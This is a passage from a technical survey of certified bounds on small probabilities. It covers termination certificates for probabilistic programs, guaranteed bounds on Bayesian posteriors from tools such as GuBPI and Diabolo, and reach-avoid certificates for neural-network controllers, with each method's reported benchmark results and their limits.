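Later work extends lower bounds to programs that may run forever. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) gives a counterexample to an earlier proof rule and repairs it. The new rule uses the fact that if a program terminates with probability p, then for any smaller probability q, it terminates with probability at least q without leaving some finite set of states. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) combine a certificate that bounds the probability of leaving a chosen region with one that proves the program reaches its goal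 if it stays inside. Their example is a gambler who starts with 10 coins and wins each one-coin bet with probability 0.51. The true probability of ruin is 0.6703, and a region of up to 49 coins gives a lower bound of 0.62. Larger regions bring the bound as close to the true value as desired.

Kura, Unno and Tsukada (2025), in *Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points*, prove exact lower bounds for some programs of this kind. They start from a valid upper bound U and look for a non-negative function R that falls by at least U per step on average. Since R can't fall below zero, the average of U over unfinished runs must shrink to zero. Any function that stays below U and satisfies the reversed condition is then a lower bound. For the walk that stops with probability ½, they choose U = (½)ˣ and R = 18 × (⅔)ˣ for positive x, and prove the exact value.

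They found that certificate by hand because their tool doesn't support exponential functions. The tool checks a bound that the user proposes, using a constraint solver instead of numerical optimisation to avoid rounding errors. On 14 small programs, it proved lower and upper bounds that both equal the exact value, each in under nine seconds. Several of these concern expected running times, not probabilities. On six harder problems, the tool attempted weaker lower bounds and proved five of them. The benchmark set leaves out programs whose certificates require non-polynomial functions, so it provides little evidence about rare events, for which exponentials are often the natural choice.

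### More flexible templates

Piecewise bounds could help with programs like the coupon collector, where the risk changes unevenly. *Piecewise Linear Expectation Analysis via k-Induction for Probabilistic Programs* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) finds piecewise linear bounds by looking several loop iterations ahead instead of one. In one of its examples, a walker takes longer and longer steps until a coin toss ends the walk. If the step size and distance both start at 1, the expected final distance is 4, and the method gives a lower bound of 3.625 and an upper bound of 4.

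Yang and colleagues tested upper bounds on 13 loops. Most took under a minute, and several of the results are exact. But the bounds are on expected values, and in one benchmark Yang and colleagues replaced a failure probability with an expected value to suit the method. They also modified six of the loops, in some cases because the original was too easy or too hard. The evidence for piecewise bounds in general is stronger than the evidence for using them on small risks.

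A neural network is an even more flexible choice for the function f. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2023) train a small network, then use a constraint solver to check the conditions for every possible state. If the solver finds a violation, they add that state to the training data and repeat the process. The final bound is sound even though the training is approximate. Later work uses similar certificates for neural-network controllers.

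On 17 programs, the average upper bounds ranged from 0.0022 to 0.14. The networks produced bounds for four programs that linear templates couldn't handle and clearly tighter bounds for six others. For one of those six, a robot crossing near a cliff, the networks lowered the bound from 0.45 to below 0.06. The linear templates gave slightly tighter bounds on the remaining seven.

None of these bounds is close to one in a million, and at least one is loose by many orders of magnitude. The program repulse100 is the downward-drifting walk from the table with a limit of 100 instead of 1,000. A linear template bounds its failure probability at 0.099 and the network bounds it at 0.027, but an exponential template would give about 10⁻¹⁹. The network computes a piecewise linear function, and its three neurons allow at most three bends. For this walk, the slope can at most double at each bend, because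 otherwise the expected next value would exceed the current one. A certificate for 10⁻¹⁹ would therefore need more than fifty bends.

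## Reported bounds on Bayesian posterior probabilities

Statisticians can learn from data by writing a probabilistic program that describes how the data could arise, then conditioning it on what they observed. Conditioning turns the original probability of an event into a posterior probability, which is how likely the event is given the observation. Three groups of results since 2022 give certified bounds on posteriors for programs with loops. Most of the published figures are for fairly common events, and many of the rest are plots or have too few digits to show a probability near one in a million.

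### A posterior is a ratio

In the two-pump system, the backup runs at least once in one job out of 1,001, and both pumps fail in one out of 1,000,001. Every failure involves the backup, so given a log entry that the backup ran during a job, the posterior probability that the job ended with both pumps down is the second probability divided by the first, or 0.001001.

A tool that has only bounds must bound both parts of this fraction. Let the probability of the event together with the observation lie between a₁ and a₂, and the probability of the observation alone between z₁ and z₂. Then

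a₁/z₂ ≤ posterior ≤ a₂/z₁.

The bound ratio of the posterior is the product of the bound ratios of its numerator and denominator. If a tool bounds both to within 1%, it bounds the posterior to within about 2%, however rare the event or the observation. Conditioning is harder for methods that control only the absolute error, such as those that leave some runs unexplored and use worst-case bounds for them. The table shows the effect on the pump model if its unexplored runs have a total probability of 10⁻⁹.

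| Observation | Its probability | Bounds on the probability of failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | [1.000 × 10⁻⁶, 1.001 × 10⁻⁶] | 1.001 |
| Backup ran at least once | 9.99 × 10⁻⁴ | [0.001001, 0.001002] | 1.001 |
| Backup ran at least twice | 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ | [0.0010, 0.0020] | 2.0 |
| Backup ran at least three times | 9.95 × 10⁻¹⁰ | [0.0005, 1] | 2,000 |

The true posterior is 0.001001 in each of the last three rows because the chance of failure depends only on the current state. The observation, however, gets rarer with each repetition. By the third, it is about as unlikely as the unexplored runs, so the bounds barely constrain the posterior.

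A tool can bound a posterior of 10⁻⁶ to within a factor of two only if the unexplored runs have at most about a millionth of the observation's probability. A particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the unexplored runs could have a total probability of at most about 10⁻³⁶, and typical data sets are longer. The requirement is easier to meet because a tool can discard a run as soon as it contradicts the data, so only the runs that still fit count as unexplored.

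The formula's upper bound is also a little looser than necessary. It counts the unexplored runs toward the event but not toward the total, although any run that shows the event and fits the observation belongs in both. Counting them in both lowers the last upper bound in the table from 1 to 0.50.

Many statistical models use a softer form of conditioning, which multiplies each run's weight by how well the run fits the data instead of rejecting runs that contradict it. The posterior is then the total weight of the runs that show the event, divided by the total weight of all runs. Weights can exceed 1, so even very improbable runs may matter. For example, a loop that stops with probability ½ in each round and otherwise multiplies the weight by 1.5 has a total weight of ½ × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 2. With a factor of 3, the sum is infinite and no posterior exists. Without a limit on the weight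 of unexplored runs, the only safe upper bound on the total is infinity, so the bounds on the posterior are [0, ∞].

### Splitting random draws into intervals

*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) presents GuBPI, a tool for bounding posterior probabilities. Its main example is a pedestrian lost on a long road, between 0 and 3 km from home. The pedestrian repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 km in a random direction until reaching home, where a step counter shows a total of 1.1 km. The counter's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 km. The task is to infer where the walk started.

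GuBPI bounds such a posterior as follows:

1. Treat every random draw as an unknown number between 0 and 1 and follow both branches of every condition. Each path through the program then has a list of conditions on the draws and a formula for its weight.
2. Stop at a chosen depth. Replace the rest of an unfinished loop with one interval that contains its result and another that contains any weight it can still contribute.
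3. On each path, cut the range of every draw into small intervals. A choice of one interval per draw is a box.
4. For the lower bound on the event's weight, multiply each box's volume by the smallest weight in it, and add up the boxes that certainly belong to the event. For the upper bound, use the largest weight and all boxes that might belong.
5. Bound the total weight in the same way, and divide.

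If a program draws x uniformly from [0, 1] and weights each run by x, the posterior probability that x is below ½ is exactly ¼. With ten equal intervals, the event's weight lies in [0.10, 0.15] and the total weight in [0.45, 0.55], so the posterior lies in [0.18, 0.33]. With a thousand intervals, it lies in [0.2492, 0.2508]. The width of the bounds is about 1.5 divided by the number of intervals, so a width of 10⁻⁶ would take 1.5 million intervals. For a program with six draws, even ten intervals per draw produce a million boxes.

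Bounding a small posterior probability tightly requires fine intervals only where the event happens. In the same program, the posterior probability that x is below 0.001 is one in a million. A thousand equal intervals give the bounds [0, 2.0 × 10⁻⁶], and splitting only the first interval into ten pieces tightens them to [9.0 × 10⁻⁷, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶]. GuBPI has a faster mode for programs with linear conditions and weights that uses a similar approach, splitting the range of weights that occur within the event into equal pieces.

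Interval arithmetic also loses precision when a program uses the same draw twice. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the rules give x − x a range from −0.1 to 0.1, although the answer is always 0. Beutner and colleagues prove that the bounds can be made as close to the true posterior as desired for programs that avoid certain kinds of repeated use and satisfy mild technical conditions. However, tight upper bounds may need infinitely many boxes.

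### GuBPI's published bounds

The numerical bounds in the paper come from 18 queries on programs without any conditioning, which Beutner and colleagues took from the tests of an older tool. (For some queries the two tools contradict each other, which is a question of correctness, not tightness.) GuBPI took between 0.18 and 124 seconds per query. Fourteen of the intervals have a printed width of 0.0001 or 0.0002. The other four concern a single program and get wider as the query covers larger values of its variable c:

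| Event | Certified bounds | Width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| c ≤ 1 | [0.1899, 0.1903] | 0.0004 | 21 s |
| c ≤ 2 | [0.3705, 0.3720] | 0.0015 | 21 s |
| c ≤ 5 | [0.7438, 0.7668] | 0.023 | 25 s |
| c ≤ 8 | [0.8682, 0.9666] | 0.098 | 27 s |

In the last row, the opposite event, c > 8, has bounds of [0.033, 0.132], a ratio of almost four.

The table gives these figures to only four decimals, so the narrowest nonzero width it can show is 0.0001. The actual widths may be far smaller. One interval is [0.0000, 0.0001], so the table doesn't show whether GuBPI gives tight bounds on small probabilities.

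Bounds on actual posteriors appear as histograms with an upper and a lower line, without numbers. Beutner and colleagues call the bounds for several models without loops relatively loose but still useful. The bounds for the pedestrian model took 84 minutes to compute and were tight enough to prove that Pyro's implementation of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, had produced a wrong posterior. A statistical check of the same sampler ran for 32 hours without a clear result, and a conclusive run would have taken more than 300 hours.

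GuBPI's running time rises steeply with the number of dimensions. On a one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, GuBPI took 39 seconds and the statistical check took an hour. On the two-dimensional version, GuBPI took four hours and the check took an hour and a half.

### Polynomials instead of paths

GuBPI follows paths one by one, and there can be too many to follow. *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023; published at PLDI 2024) avoids this with a certificate much like the one for the tortoise and the hare. Its lead author is not the Wang of that earlier study. For the pedestrian, the method looks for a polynomial h of the current position and the distance walked so far. If h is never smaller than its average one step later, where the actual weight replaces h once the pedestrian gets home, then h is an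 upper bound on the expected final weight. Reversing the inequality gives a valid lower bound here, because the walk ends with probability 1 and both the weight and h are bounded.

Polynomials fit badly over an unlimited range, so the method cuts the model off where the position or the distance exceeds 5 km. Anyone who gets that far has walked at least 5 km, and the weight of such a walk is below 2.1 × 10⁻³³⁰, so the cutoff discards almost nothing. The method also divides the starting points into short stretches and finds a separate polynomial for each. It averages these over all starting points to bound the total weight, bounds the weight of the event in the same way, and divides the event's weight by the total.

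The worked example replaces the bell curve for the step counter with a polynomial accurate to within 10⁻⁵, and widens the bounds to allow for the error. This has little effect for likely starting points, but for unlikely ones the allowance can be much larger than the true weight. A pedestrian who starts 2.9 km from home must walk at least 2.9 km, so the counter would have to be off by at least 18 standard deviations to show 1.1 km. The true weight is below 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰, far smaller than the allowance of 10⁻⁵. A more accurate polynomial would reduce the allowance but require more computation.

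Wang and colleagues report running times in tables but show posterior bounds only in plots, so they give no numerical widths. For ten models that earlier tools could not handle, each bound took between 15 and 104 seconds to compute. One models how species multiply, using a loop that multiplies the weight by 1.1 at each birth. The method covers such programs if the probability of a long run falls faster than the weight can grow.

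The polynomial method was up to 15 times faster than GuBPI and gave similar or tighter bounds. On the original pedestrian example, it took two thirds of GuBPI's time, but its upper bounds were slightly higher for starting points within 0.7 km of home. It did clearly better on six variants, and on four of these GuBPI returned only [0, ∞].

The variants probably favour the polynomial method. They raise the standard deviation of the step counter's error from 0.1 km to 5 km, so a 10 km walk has about a fifth of the maximum weight instead of almost none. Long walks then contribute to the posterior, and GuBPI has to summarise them crudely once it reaches its depth limit.

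Wang and colleagues also warn that their numerical solvers can make rounding errors large enough to invalidate a bound.

### Diabolo and unfinished loops

Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) get much more precise results for a simpler class of programs in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, which appeared at POPL 2025. Their tool, Diabolo, accepts programs with non-negative integer variables, sampling from discrete distributions, and observations that a run either satisfies or fails. It calculates in exact fractions.

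In the introductory puzzle, someone throws a die until it shows a 6, and every throw turns out to be even. The average number of throws is then 1.5, because a long series is unlikely to contain no odd number. Most people answer three, as if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6.

Diabolo's first method follows the loop for a fixed number of rounds and treats the rest as truncation does. After two throws, an odd number has appeared with probability 2/3, the first throw was a 6 with probability 1/6, and the second was the first 6 after an even throw with probability 1/18. The remaining 1/9 is unfinished. The weight of "one throw" is therefore between 1/6 and 5/18, the total weight is between 2/9 and 1/3, and the posterior is between 1/2 and 5/4. (Counting the unfinished runs in both places, as with the pump, would lower the upper bound to 5/6. The true value is 2/3.)

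Each further throw divides the probability of the unfinished runs by three, so even small posteriors are easy to bound. The posterior probability that the series takes exactly 13 throws is 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. After 20 rounds, the same formula bounds this probability within [1.2544 × 10⁻⁶, 1.2556 × 10⁻⁶], where the ratio of the upper bound to the lower is 1.001. Diabolo followed this loop for 40 rounds in 0.005 seconds.

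This method's weakness is that it adds the probability of the unfinished runs to the upper bound for every outcome, so even the bound for a million throws is at least that probability. It also gives no upper bound on an average, since the unfinished runs could end with any number.

The second method bounds the whole distribution with a curve that falls geometrically. Consider a counter that goes up by one for each head and stops at the first tail, so that it ends at n with probability (½)ⁿ⁺¹. Start from the curve αⁿ, for some α between ½ and 1. One round of the loop shifts the curve up by one and halves it, which leaves at most c = 1/(2α) times the original curve. All rounds together therefore contribute at most 1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c) times as much, and half of it leaves the loop at any given count. This gives

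P(counter ends at n) ≤ ½ × αⁿ/(1 − c) = αⁿ⁺¹/(2α − 1).

For n = 20, the true probability is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. The best α, 0.525, gives an upper bound of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is 56 times too high. Diabolo tightens the bound by following some rounds exactly and using the curve only for the rest. Zaiser and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds followed. The counter's true average is 1, and their upper bound on it fell from 11.09 without this step to 1.006 with 30 rounds and 1.000037 with 50.

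For larger programs, the tool must solve dozens or hundreds of polynomial inequalities to find a suitable curve. It uses a fast numerical solver and then checks the solution in exact fractions, which avoids the rounding problem in Wang and colleagues' polynomial method.

Zaiser and colleagues tested the second method on 43 programs, including 14 of their own. They excluded another 27 that rely on features Diabolo doesn't support, such as continuous distributions, negative numbers or comparisons between two variables. The tool found a geometric bound for 37 of the 43, in at most three seconds each. Of the other six, five have no such bound and one exceeded the five-minute limit. Tight bounds are harder to find, and two of the 37 programs timed out when the tool tried to find a tight bound on the average.

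Diabolo's first method is also much faster than GuBPI when both produce the same bounds. It took 0.0008 seconds for the die puzzle and 0.002 seconds for a random walk, while GuBPI took 156 and 90 seconds, respectively. GuBPI spends much of its time on computations for continuous draws that these programs don't need.

### Slow tails and extra dimensions

Diabolo's main table gives bounds on averages, most of them within a few percent of the true value. The bounds are much looser for random walks, especially multidimensional ones. In the table below, the decay rate is the certified factor by which the probability eventually falls each time the result grows by one.

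| Program | Decay rate | Growth needed for a millionfold drop | Rounds followed | Bounds on the average | Ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss counter | 0.504 | 20 | 30 | [0.9999, 1.006] | 1.006 | 0.12 s |
| Random walk, one dimension | 0.868 | 98 | 70 | [1.999, 2.542] | 1.27 | 1.5 s |
| Random walk, two dimensions | 0.939 | 218 | 70 | [7.394, 100.4] | 14 | 80 s |
| Random walk, three dimensions | 0.981 | 728 | 30 | [9.443, 685,000] | 73,000 | 290 s |

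Thirty rounds cover all but a billionth of the counter's runs, so the curve for the remainder hardly matters. In the three-dimensional walk, a large share of the runs is probably unfinished after 30 rounds, and the curve has to cover all of them. Averaging makes this worse because it weights each unlikely long run by its length. The lower bound of 9.443 is less affected, and the true average, which nobody has determined, may well be closer to it than to 685,000.

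More rounds would tighten the bounds, but each round takes more computation as dimensions are added, because Diabolo stores a probability for every combination of values. The three-dimensional walk took 290 of the 300 seconds allowed, with less than half as many rounds as the other two walks.

The other methods have a similar weakness. The number of boxes in GuBPI multiplies with every draw. A general polynomial of degree 6 has 28 coefficients with two variables and 210 with four. Wang and colleagues list this growth as a limitation, although they found that degrees up to 10 were enough for their models.

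Diabolo's curves also treat the tails of different variables as independent. In one test, a program raises two counters together and then lowers them together until both are 0. The true average of the result is 0, but Diabolo gives bounds of [0, 0.007] because it can't rule out that one counter stays high while the other is low.

### The smallest published posterior

One result in Diabolo's table is far below one in a million. It is for a program named brp_obs, apparently a version of the bounded retransmission protocol, which resends a lost message a limited number of times. The bounds are [4.989 × 10⁻¹⁰, 1.489 × 10⁻⁹], so the upper bound is about three times the lower, and the computation took 0.61 seconds. The true value agrees with the lower bound to four digits, so all of the looseness visible at this precision is in the upper bound.

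Zaiser and colleagues list this as an expected value, not as the probability of an event. The variable can only be 0, 1, 2 and so on, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it is at least 1 can't exceed its expected value. The posterior probability of a non-zero result is therefore below 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. If the variable is only ever 0 or 1, its expected value equals that probability, so the lower bound applies as well. Otherwise the probability could be smaller than the lower bound.

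This is one result for a small program, though it comes from an independent benchmark collection. Together with the die calculation, it suggests that a small posterior probability does not by itself prevent tight bounds if loops end quickly and few variables interact.

*Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) extends posterior bounds from a program's final result to the whole course of a run. For example, it can bound the probability that a system never enters an unsafe state, given its sensor readings. The method finds certificates automatically and also covers liveness properties, which require that something keeps happening or eventually happens.

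### When an exact answer is available

Bounds are unnecessary if a tool can compute the posterior exactly. PSI, an exact solver based on computer algebra, took 0.04 to 0.14 seconds on 12 small discrete programs. GuBPI also found the exact answers, in 0.18 to 1.92 seconds. According to Beutner and colleagues, the exact solver Dice can handle discrete programs with hundreds of thousands of random variables when their structure lets it split the problem into parts. For such a solver, a posterior of 10⁻⁶ is no harder to compute than any other, provided it keeps enough digits.

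If a model has finitely many states, and the state records whether a run has violated an observation, a model checker can also compute the posterior's numerator and denominator separately. If each has a relative error of at most 10⁻⁶, as in QComp's ε-correct track, the posterior's relative error is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Exact methods have trouble with unbounded loops. Polar, a tool that computes exact averages for certain loops without conditioning, finished 11 of 18 programs within five minutes, while Diabolo bounded the averages of 16. Another method gives exact posteriors for single loops, but the user must supply the general form of the solution, which Zaiser and colleagues consider the hardest part of the problem.

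A common workaround is to cut the loop off after a fixed number of rounds and solve the shortened program exactly, but the result can be misleading. In one program from PSI's collection, cutting the loop off after ten rounds creates a spike at 10 that the original program doesn't have. Diabolo's first method makes this workaround sound by also tracking the probability of the unfinished runs. Any exact solver for programs without loops could do the same.

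## Reported guarantees for neural-network controllers under random disturbance

Certificates like the one for the tortoise and the hare also work for robots and vehicles, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. At each step, a neural network chooses an action based on the system's exact state (controllers that act on camera images are a harder case), and a random disturbance then alters the result. The tool must prove a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, the probability of reaching a target region without first entering an unsafe one. In 2024 such bounds reached 99.9999%, a failure risk of at most one in a million, but only for systems with two or three state variables.

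### A certificate for arriving safely

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, presented the first method that gives reach-avoid guarantees without a time limit for a broad class of systems. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, is a function V of the state that meets four conditions for some number β greater than 1:

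1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every initial state.
3. V is at least β in every unsafe state.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is below β, the average of V one step later is lower than V by at least some fixed ε > 0.

The system then succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/β. By Ville's inequality, the probability that V reaches β before the run reaches the target is at most 1/β. V falls by at least ε per step on average and can't drop below zero, so with probability 1 every other run ends in the target.

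The earlier certificate for the machine with open faults has this form once its values are multiplied by two million. V is then the number of open faults, or two million after a breakdown. From one open fault, the average value of V one step later is 0.9 × 0 + 0.0999996 × 2 + 4 × 10⁻⁷ × 2,000,000 = 0.9999992, slightly less than 1, and the drop is larger with more faults. The bound on the risk is the same as before, but the strict decrease also proves that the machine eventually clears its faults.

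The guarantee covers the system only until it reaches the target. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that the system may then leave the target and become unsafe. They also note that the argument fails if a disturbance can carry the system out of the region on which V is defined, unless further conditions cover that case.

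### Training one network to certify another

For the machine, V is easy to guess. For a system steered by a neural network, V can be a second neural network. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, find it with a loop between a learner and a verifier:

1. Train a controller with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
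2. Train the certificate network on sampled states, with a penalty for every violated condition.
3. Divide the state space into cells and check a stricter version of the conditions in each one.
4. If a cell fails but a finer grid might help, split it and check again.
5. If the centre of a cell violates one of the original conditions, no finer grid can help. Add the failed cells to the training data and return to step 2.
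6. Stop when every cell passes.

The second step also adjusts the controller, so the final guarantee applies to the adjusted controller and not to the one the user supplied.

The verifier can cover infinitely many states with finitely many checks by using Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. K is the product of the constant for V, the constant for the system's dynamics, and one plus the constant for the controller. The next value of V differs by at most τK between the centre of a cell and any other point in it, where τ measures the cell's size. The fourth condition therefore holds throughout the cell if the average next value at the centre, plus τK, is below the smallest value of V in the cell.

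The verifier must also compute an upper bound on the average over the disturbance. It divides the range of possible disturbances into small pieces (144 for most of the two-dimensional tasks) and uses the worst value within each piece. This works only if the disturbance has a limited range.

### Why high guarantees need a logarithm

A guarantee of 80% requires β = 5, and one of 99.9999% requires β = 1,000,000. In the simplest task that Badings and colleagues tested, a linear system with two variables between −1.5 and 1.5, the closest initial and unsafe states are 1.15 apart. V must rise from at most 1 to at least β over that distance, so its slope must somewhere be at least 3.5 for the 80% guarantee and about 870,000 for the 99.9999% guarantee.

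Such a steep slope requires a very large grid. In an initial state V is at most 1, so its average can fall by at most 1 in the next step. The allowance τK must be smaller than that fall, so cells there can be at most about 1/870,000 wide. Covering the whole square uniformly with cells this small would take nearly seven trillion of them. Using small cells only where necessary would reduce the number, but the certificate network would still have to learn an extremely steep function.

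Badings and colleagues avoid this by training a network to represent the logarithm of V. The logarithm must be at most 0 in the initial states and at least ln β in the unsafe states. For the 99.9999% guarantee, ln β is 13.8, so the slope only needs to reach 12. V is still the same kind of certificate as before, and the advantage of an exponential form was already known from work on probabilistic programs.

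The larger gain comes from how the verifier checks the fourth condition. If log V changes by at most τK, then V changes by at most a factor of exp(τK). The verifier can therefore allow for an error proportional to V, which is small wherever V is small, whereas a direct check of V bases its error allowance everywhere on V's steepest slope. In an example for a 99.99% guarantee, the new check permits cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension. For a 99.9999% guarantee, with the other numbers unchanged, the factor would be about 6,800.

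The second improvement is a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constants. Calculating the exact constant is intractable for large neural networks, so earlier verifiers multiplied the limits for the individual layers, which can greatly overstate it. Badings and colleagues give different weights to different neurons and use the fact that common activation functions are partly linear. For a small example network, the old method gives 10 and the new one gives 4, which is the exact value.

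For real certificate networks, the upper limits on the Lipschitz constant remain loose. For the linear system at 99.9999%, the new method gave a limit of 84, while a separate solver, LipBaB, showed only that the true constant is at least 15. LipBaB's own upper limit was still 106 after ten minutes. The new method takes 0.2 seconds on its first use and 0.2 milliseconds afterwards, which matters because the loop usually needs several rounds.

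### Results up to four dimensions

The controllers and certificates each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons, except in the drone task, which used two. Badings and colleagues ran each task ten times with different random seeds on a workstation with a high-end graphics card and 512 GB of memory. They counted a two- or three-dimensional task as solved if at least eight of the ten runs finished within 30 minutes. The reported times are averages and exclude the controller's initial training.

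| Task | State dimensions | Highest certified probability | Time | Unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 s | 0 of 10 |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 s | 1 of 10 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s | 0 of 10 |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s | 0 of 10 |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 s | 0 of 10 |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 s | 1 of 10 |
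| Drone | 4 | 99.99% | up to 90 min | 5 of 10 |

A stricter threshold added little time on most tasks. When the threshold rose from 80% to 99.9999%, the time went from 47 to 42 seconds for the linear system and from 77 to 137 seconds for the pendulum. One would expect this if the amount of computation depends on ln β, which rises from 1.6 to 13.8, rather than on β, which rises from 5 to a million.

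Badings and colleagues reimplemented the earlier method and ran it on the same machine. They describe its results as generally competitive with those of Žikelić and colleagues. Their version certified a probability bound of 99.9% on the linear system in about 12 minutes and 80% on both the pendulum and collision avoidance, but no bound on the harder layout.

The logarithm accounts for most of the improvement. Alone, it reached 99.9999% on the other three two-dimensional tasks and on the triple integrator, where it took 20 minutes. The better Lipschitz constants alone did not reach 99.9999% on any task. Some tasks needed both. The logarithm alone reached only 99% on the harder layout and failed even at 80% on the planar robot.

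The number of state variables limits verification much more than the threshold does. Halving the width of every cell quadruples the number of cells in two dimensions and multiplies it by 16 in four. The drone's grid starts with about 1.3 million cells, compared with 90,000 for the linear system, even though the drone's cells are three times as wide and each of its variables has a third of the range.

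The results also depend on how the user trains the controller and tunes the learner. Badings and colleagues also started from controllers trained with four other reinforcement learning algorithms, each for three lengths of time, always aiming for a probability bound of 99.9999%. With one set of training parameters, five of the twelve combinations failed for the pendulum. With another, all twelve succeeded, but some controllers for other tasks failed. They conclude that it is difficult to find parameters that suit every task.

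### Risks that may be zero

The tables give no simulated or exact failure probabilities for these controllers, so the bound ratios are unknown. In some tasks the true risk could well be zero, because the disturbance is strictly bounded and the controller can easily counteract it.

The triple integrator, whose three variables behave roughly like a position, a speed and an acceleration, is the clearest case. One of its two starting regions has positions and speeds between 0.2 and 0.25, and the target extends from −0.2 to 0.2 in every variable. The action ranges from −1 to 1, and the disturbance moves the position by at most 0.01 per step. If the controller always chooses −0.205, the position after one step is at most

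0.25 + 0.045 × 0.25 − 0.35 × 0.205 + 0.01 = 0.1995,

which is inside the target. The other two variables also end up inside it, and the opposite action works from the other starting region. A controller this simple reaches the target in a single step with certainty, and a similar one does so for the easier linear system.

Proving the bound is harder than completing the control task, because V must decrease on average at every state outside the target where it is below one million, including states that the system never reaches from its starting region. But the true risk may be zero, so a bound of 10⁻⁶ gives little indication of how the method would perform if the risk were, for example, 5 × 10⁻⁷. The harder layout of the linear system is more informative, because unsafe blocks lie between the starting regions and the target.

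Realistic disturbances often have no strict limit. A user could cut off a normal distribution and add the probability of exceeding the cutoff to the risk. To keep this added risk below 10⁻⁶ over 100 steps, the cutoff for a single noise variable would have to be about 5.7 standard deviations. The controller and certificate would have to cover much larger disturbances than usually occur, and the guarantee would hold only for those 100 steps.

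### Barrier functions and interval abstraction

A stochastic barrier function is a similar certificate for staying safe, with no target to reach. It is never negative, starts at no more than η, and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Its expected value can grow by at most c per step, so the probability of entering an unsafe state within N steps is at most η + cN. For a bound of 10⁻⁶ over 1,000 steps, c can be at most 10⁻⁹. The time limit is often unavoidable, because a system with normally distributed disturbances will eventually leave any bounded safe region.

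Two papers from 2022 combine neural networks with stochastic barrier functions. In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, the network models how the system moves and is not the controller. Convex optimisation finds a barrier function, which gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. If this bound is too low, a linear program makes minimal corrections to the control inputs. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* uses a network as the barrier function itself, because low-degree polynomials can be too inflexible. Training already uses proven bounds on the network's output, which favours functions that will pass the final check.

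Interval abstraction reduces the problem to finite model checking. The tool divides the state space into cells and finds, for every pair of cells, the lowest and highest probability of moving from a point in the first to the second. The result is an interval MDP, whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. A model checker then computes the best and worst cases over all permitted probabilities, which gives lower and upper bounds on the risk. This is an advantage over a reach-avoid supermartingale, which gives no lower bound.

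Bounding a small probability tightly requires narrow cells. Suppose the disturbance is normally distributed, and the mean next state is 4.5 standard deviations from the unsafe region when the system starts at one end of a cell and 5.5 when it starts at the other. The probability of entering the unsafe region is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ from the first end and 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ from the second, a ratio of about 180. To keep the ratio to 2 at around five standard deviations, the cell can span only 0.13 standard deviations. If every cell were that narrow, covering a region 20 standard deviations wide in each direction would take about 22,500 cells in two dimensions and half a billion in four.

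Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, name this growth and the difficulty of bounding the transition probabilities of nonlinear systems as the main drawbacks of abstraction. The stochastic category of ARCH-COMP would be the natural place to compare abstraction tools with neural certificates on equal terms, but all the figures given above for neural controllers come from the developers' own tests.

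### Which conditions are easiest to satisfy

A method can fail to find a certificate for a system that is safe enough, because some certificate conditions are stricter than others. Cao and colleagues compared several sets of conditions on four problems with two state variables, aiming for success probabilities between 15% and 90%. They searched for polynomial certificates by convex optimisation and for small neural-network certificates with a learner-verifier loop of at most ten rounds.

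The reach-avoid supermartingale was among the more restrictive options. It requires a region that the system can never leave, and only one of the four problems, taken from the work of Žikelić and colleagues, was sure to have one. On that problem, with two hidden layers of four neurons and a threshold of 80%, the search failed for the supermartingale and for a variant that shrinks by a constant factor per step, but succeeded within 34 seconds for three newer sets of conditions. With eight neurons per layer, the search succeeded for all five.

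Two of the newer sets solved all four problems, using either polynomials or networks. In theory they are also nearly complete, meaning that for a single initial state and any threshold strictly below the true probability, a suitable function always exists, though it may be neither a polynomial nor a small network. Reversing the inequalities in one of them gives an upper bound on the probability of success, and so a lower bound on the risk. The experiments cover only lower bounds on the probability of success, so they give no bound ratios.

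On two of the four problems, the search for a neural network failed, while convex optimisation found polynomials in under 20 seconds. However, the optimisation only works for systems with polynomial dynamics, which excludes most neural-network controllers. The comparison used thresholds of at most 90%, so it provides no evidence on which conditions would be best for a risk of one in a million.

### Certificates that change over time

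Mazouz and colleagues use a separate polynomial for each number of remaining steps, instead of a single function that has to describe the chance of success at every stage of a run. With no steps left, the true probability of success is 1 inside the target and 0 outside. A polynomial can't jump from 1 to 0, so the method permits some error at that stage and a little more at each earlier step. The certified bound is the lowest value of the polynomial for the full run over the initial states, minus the permitted errors.

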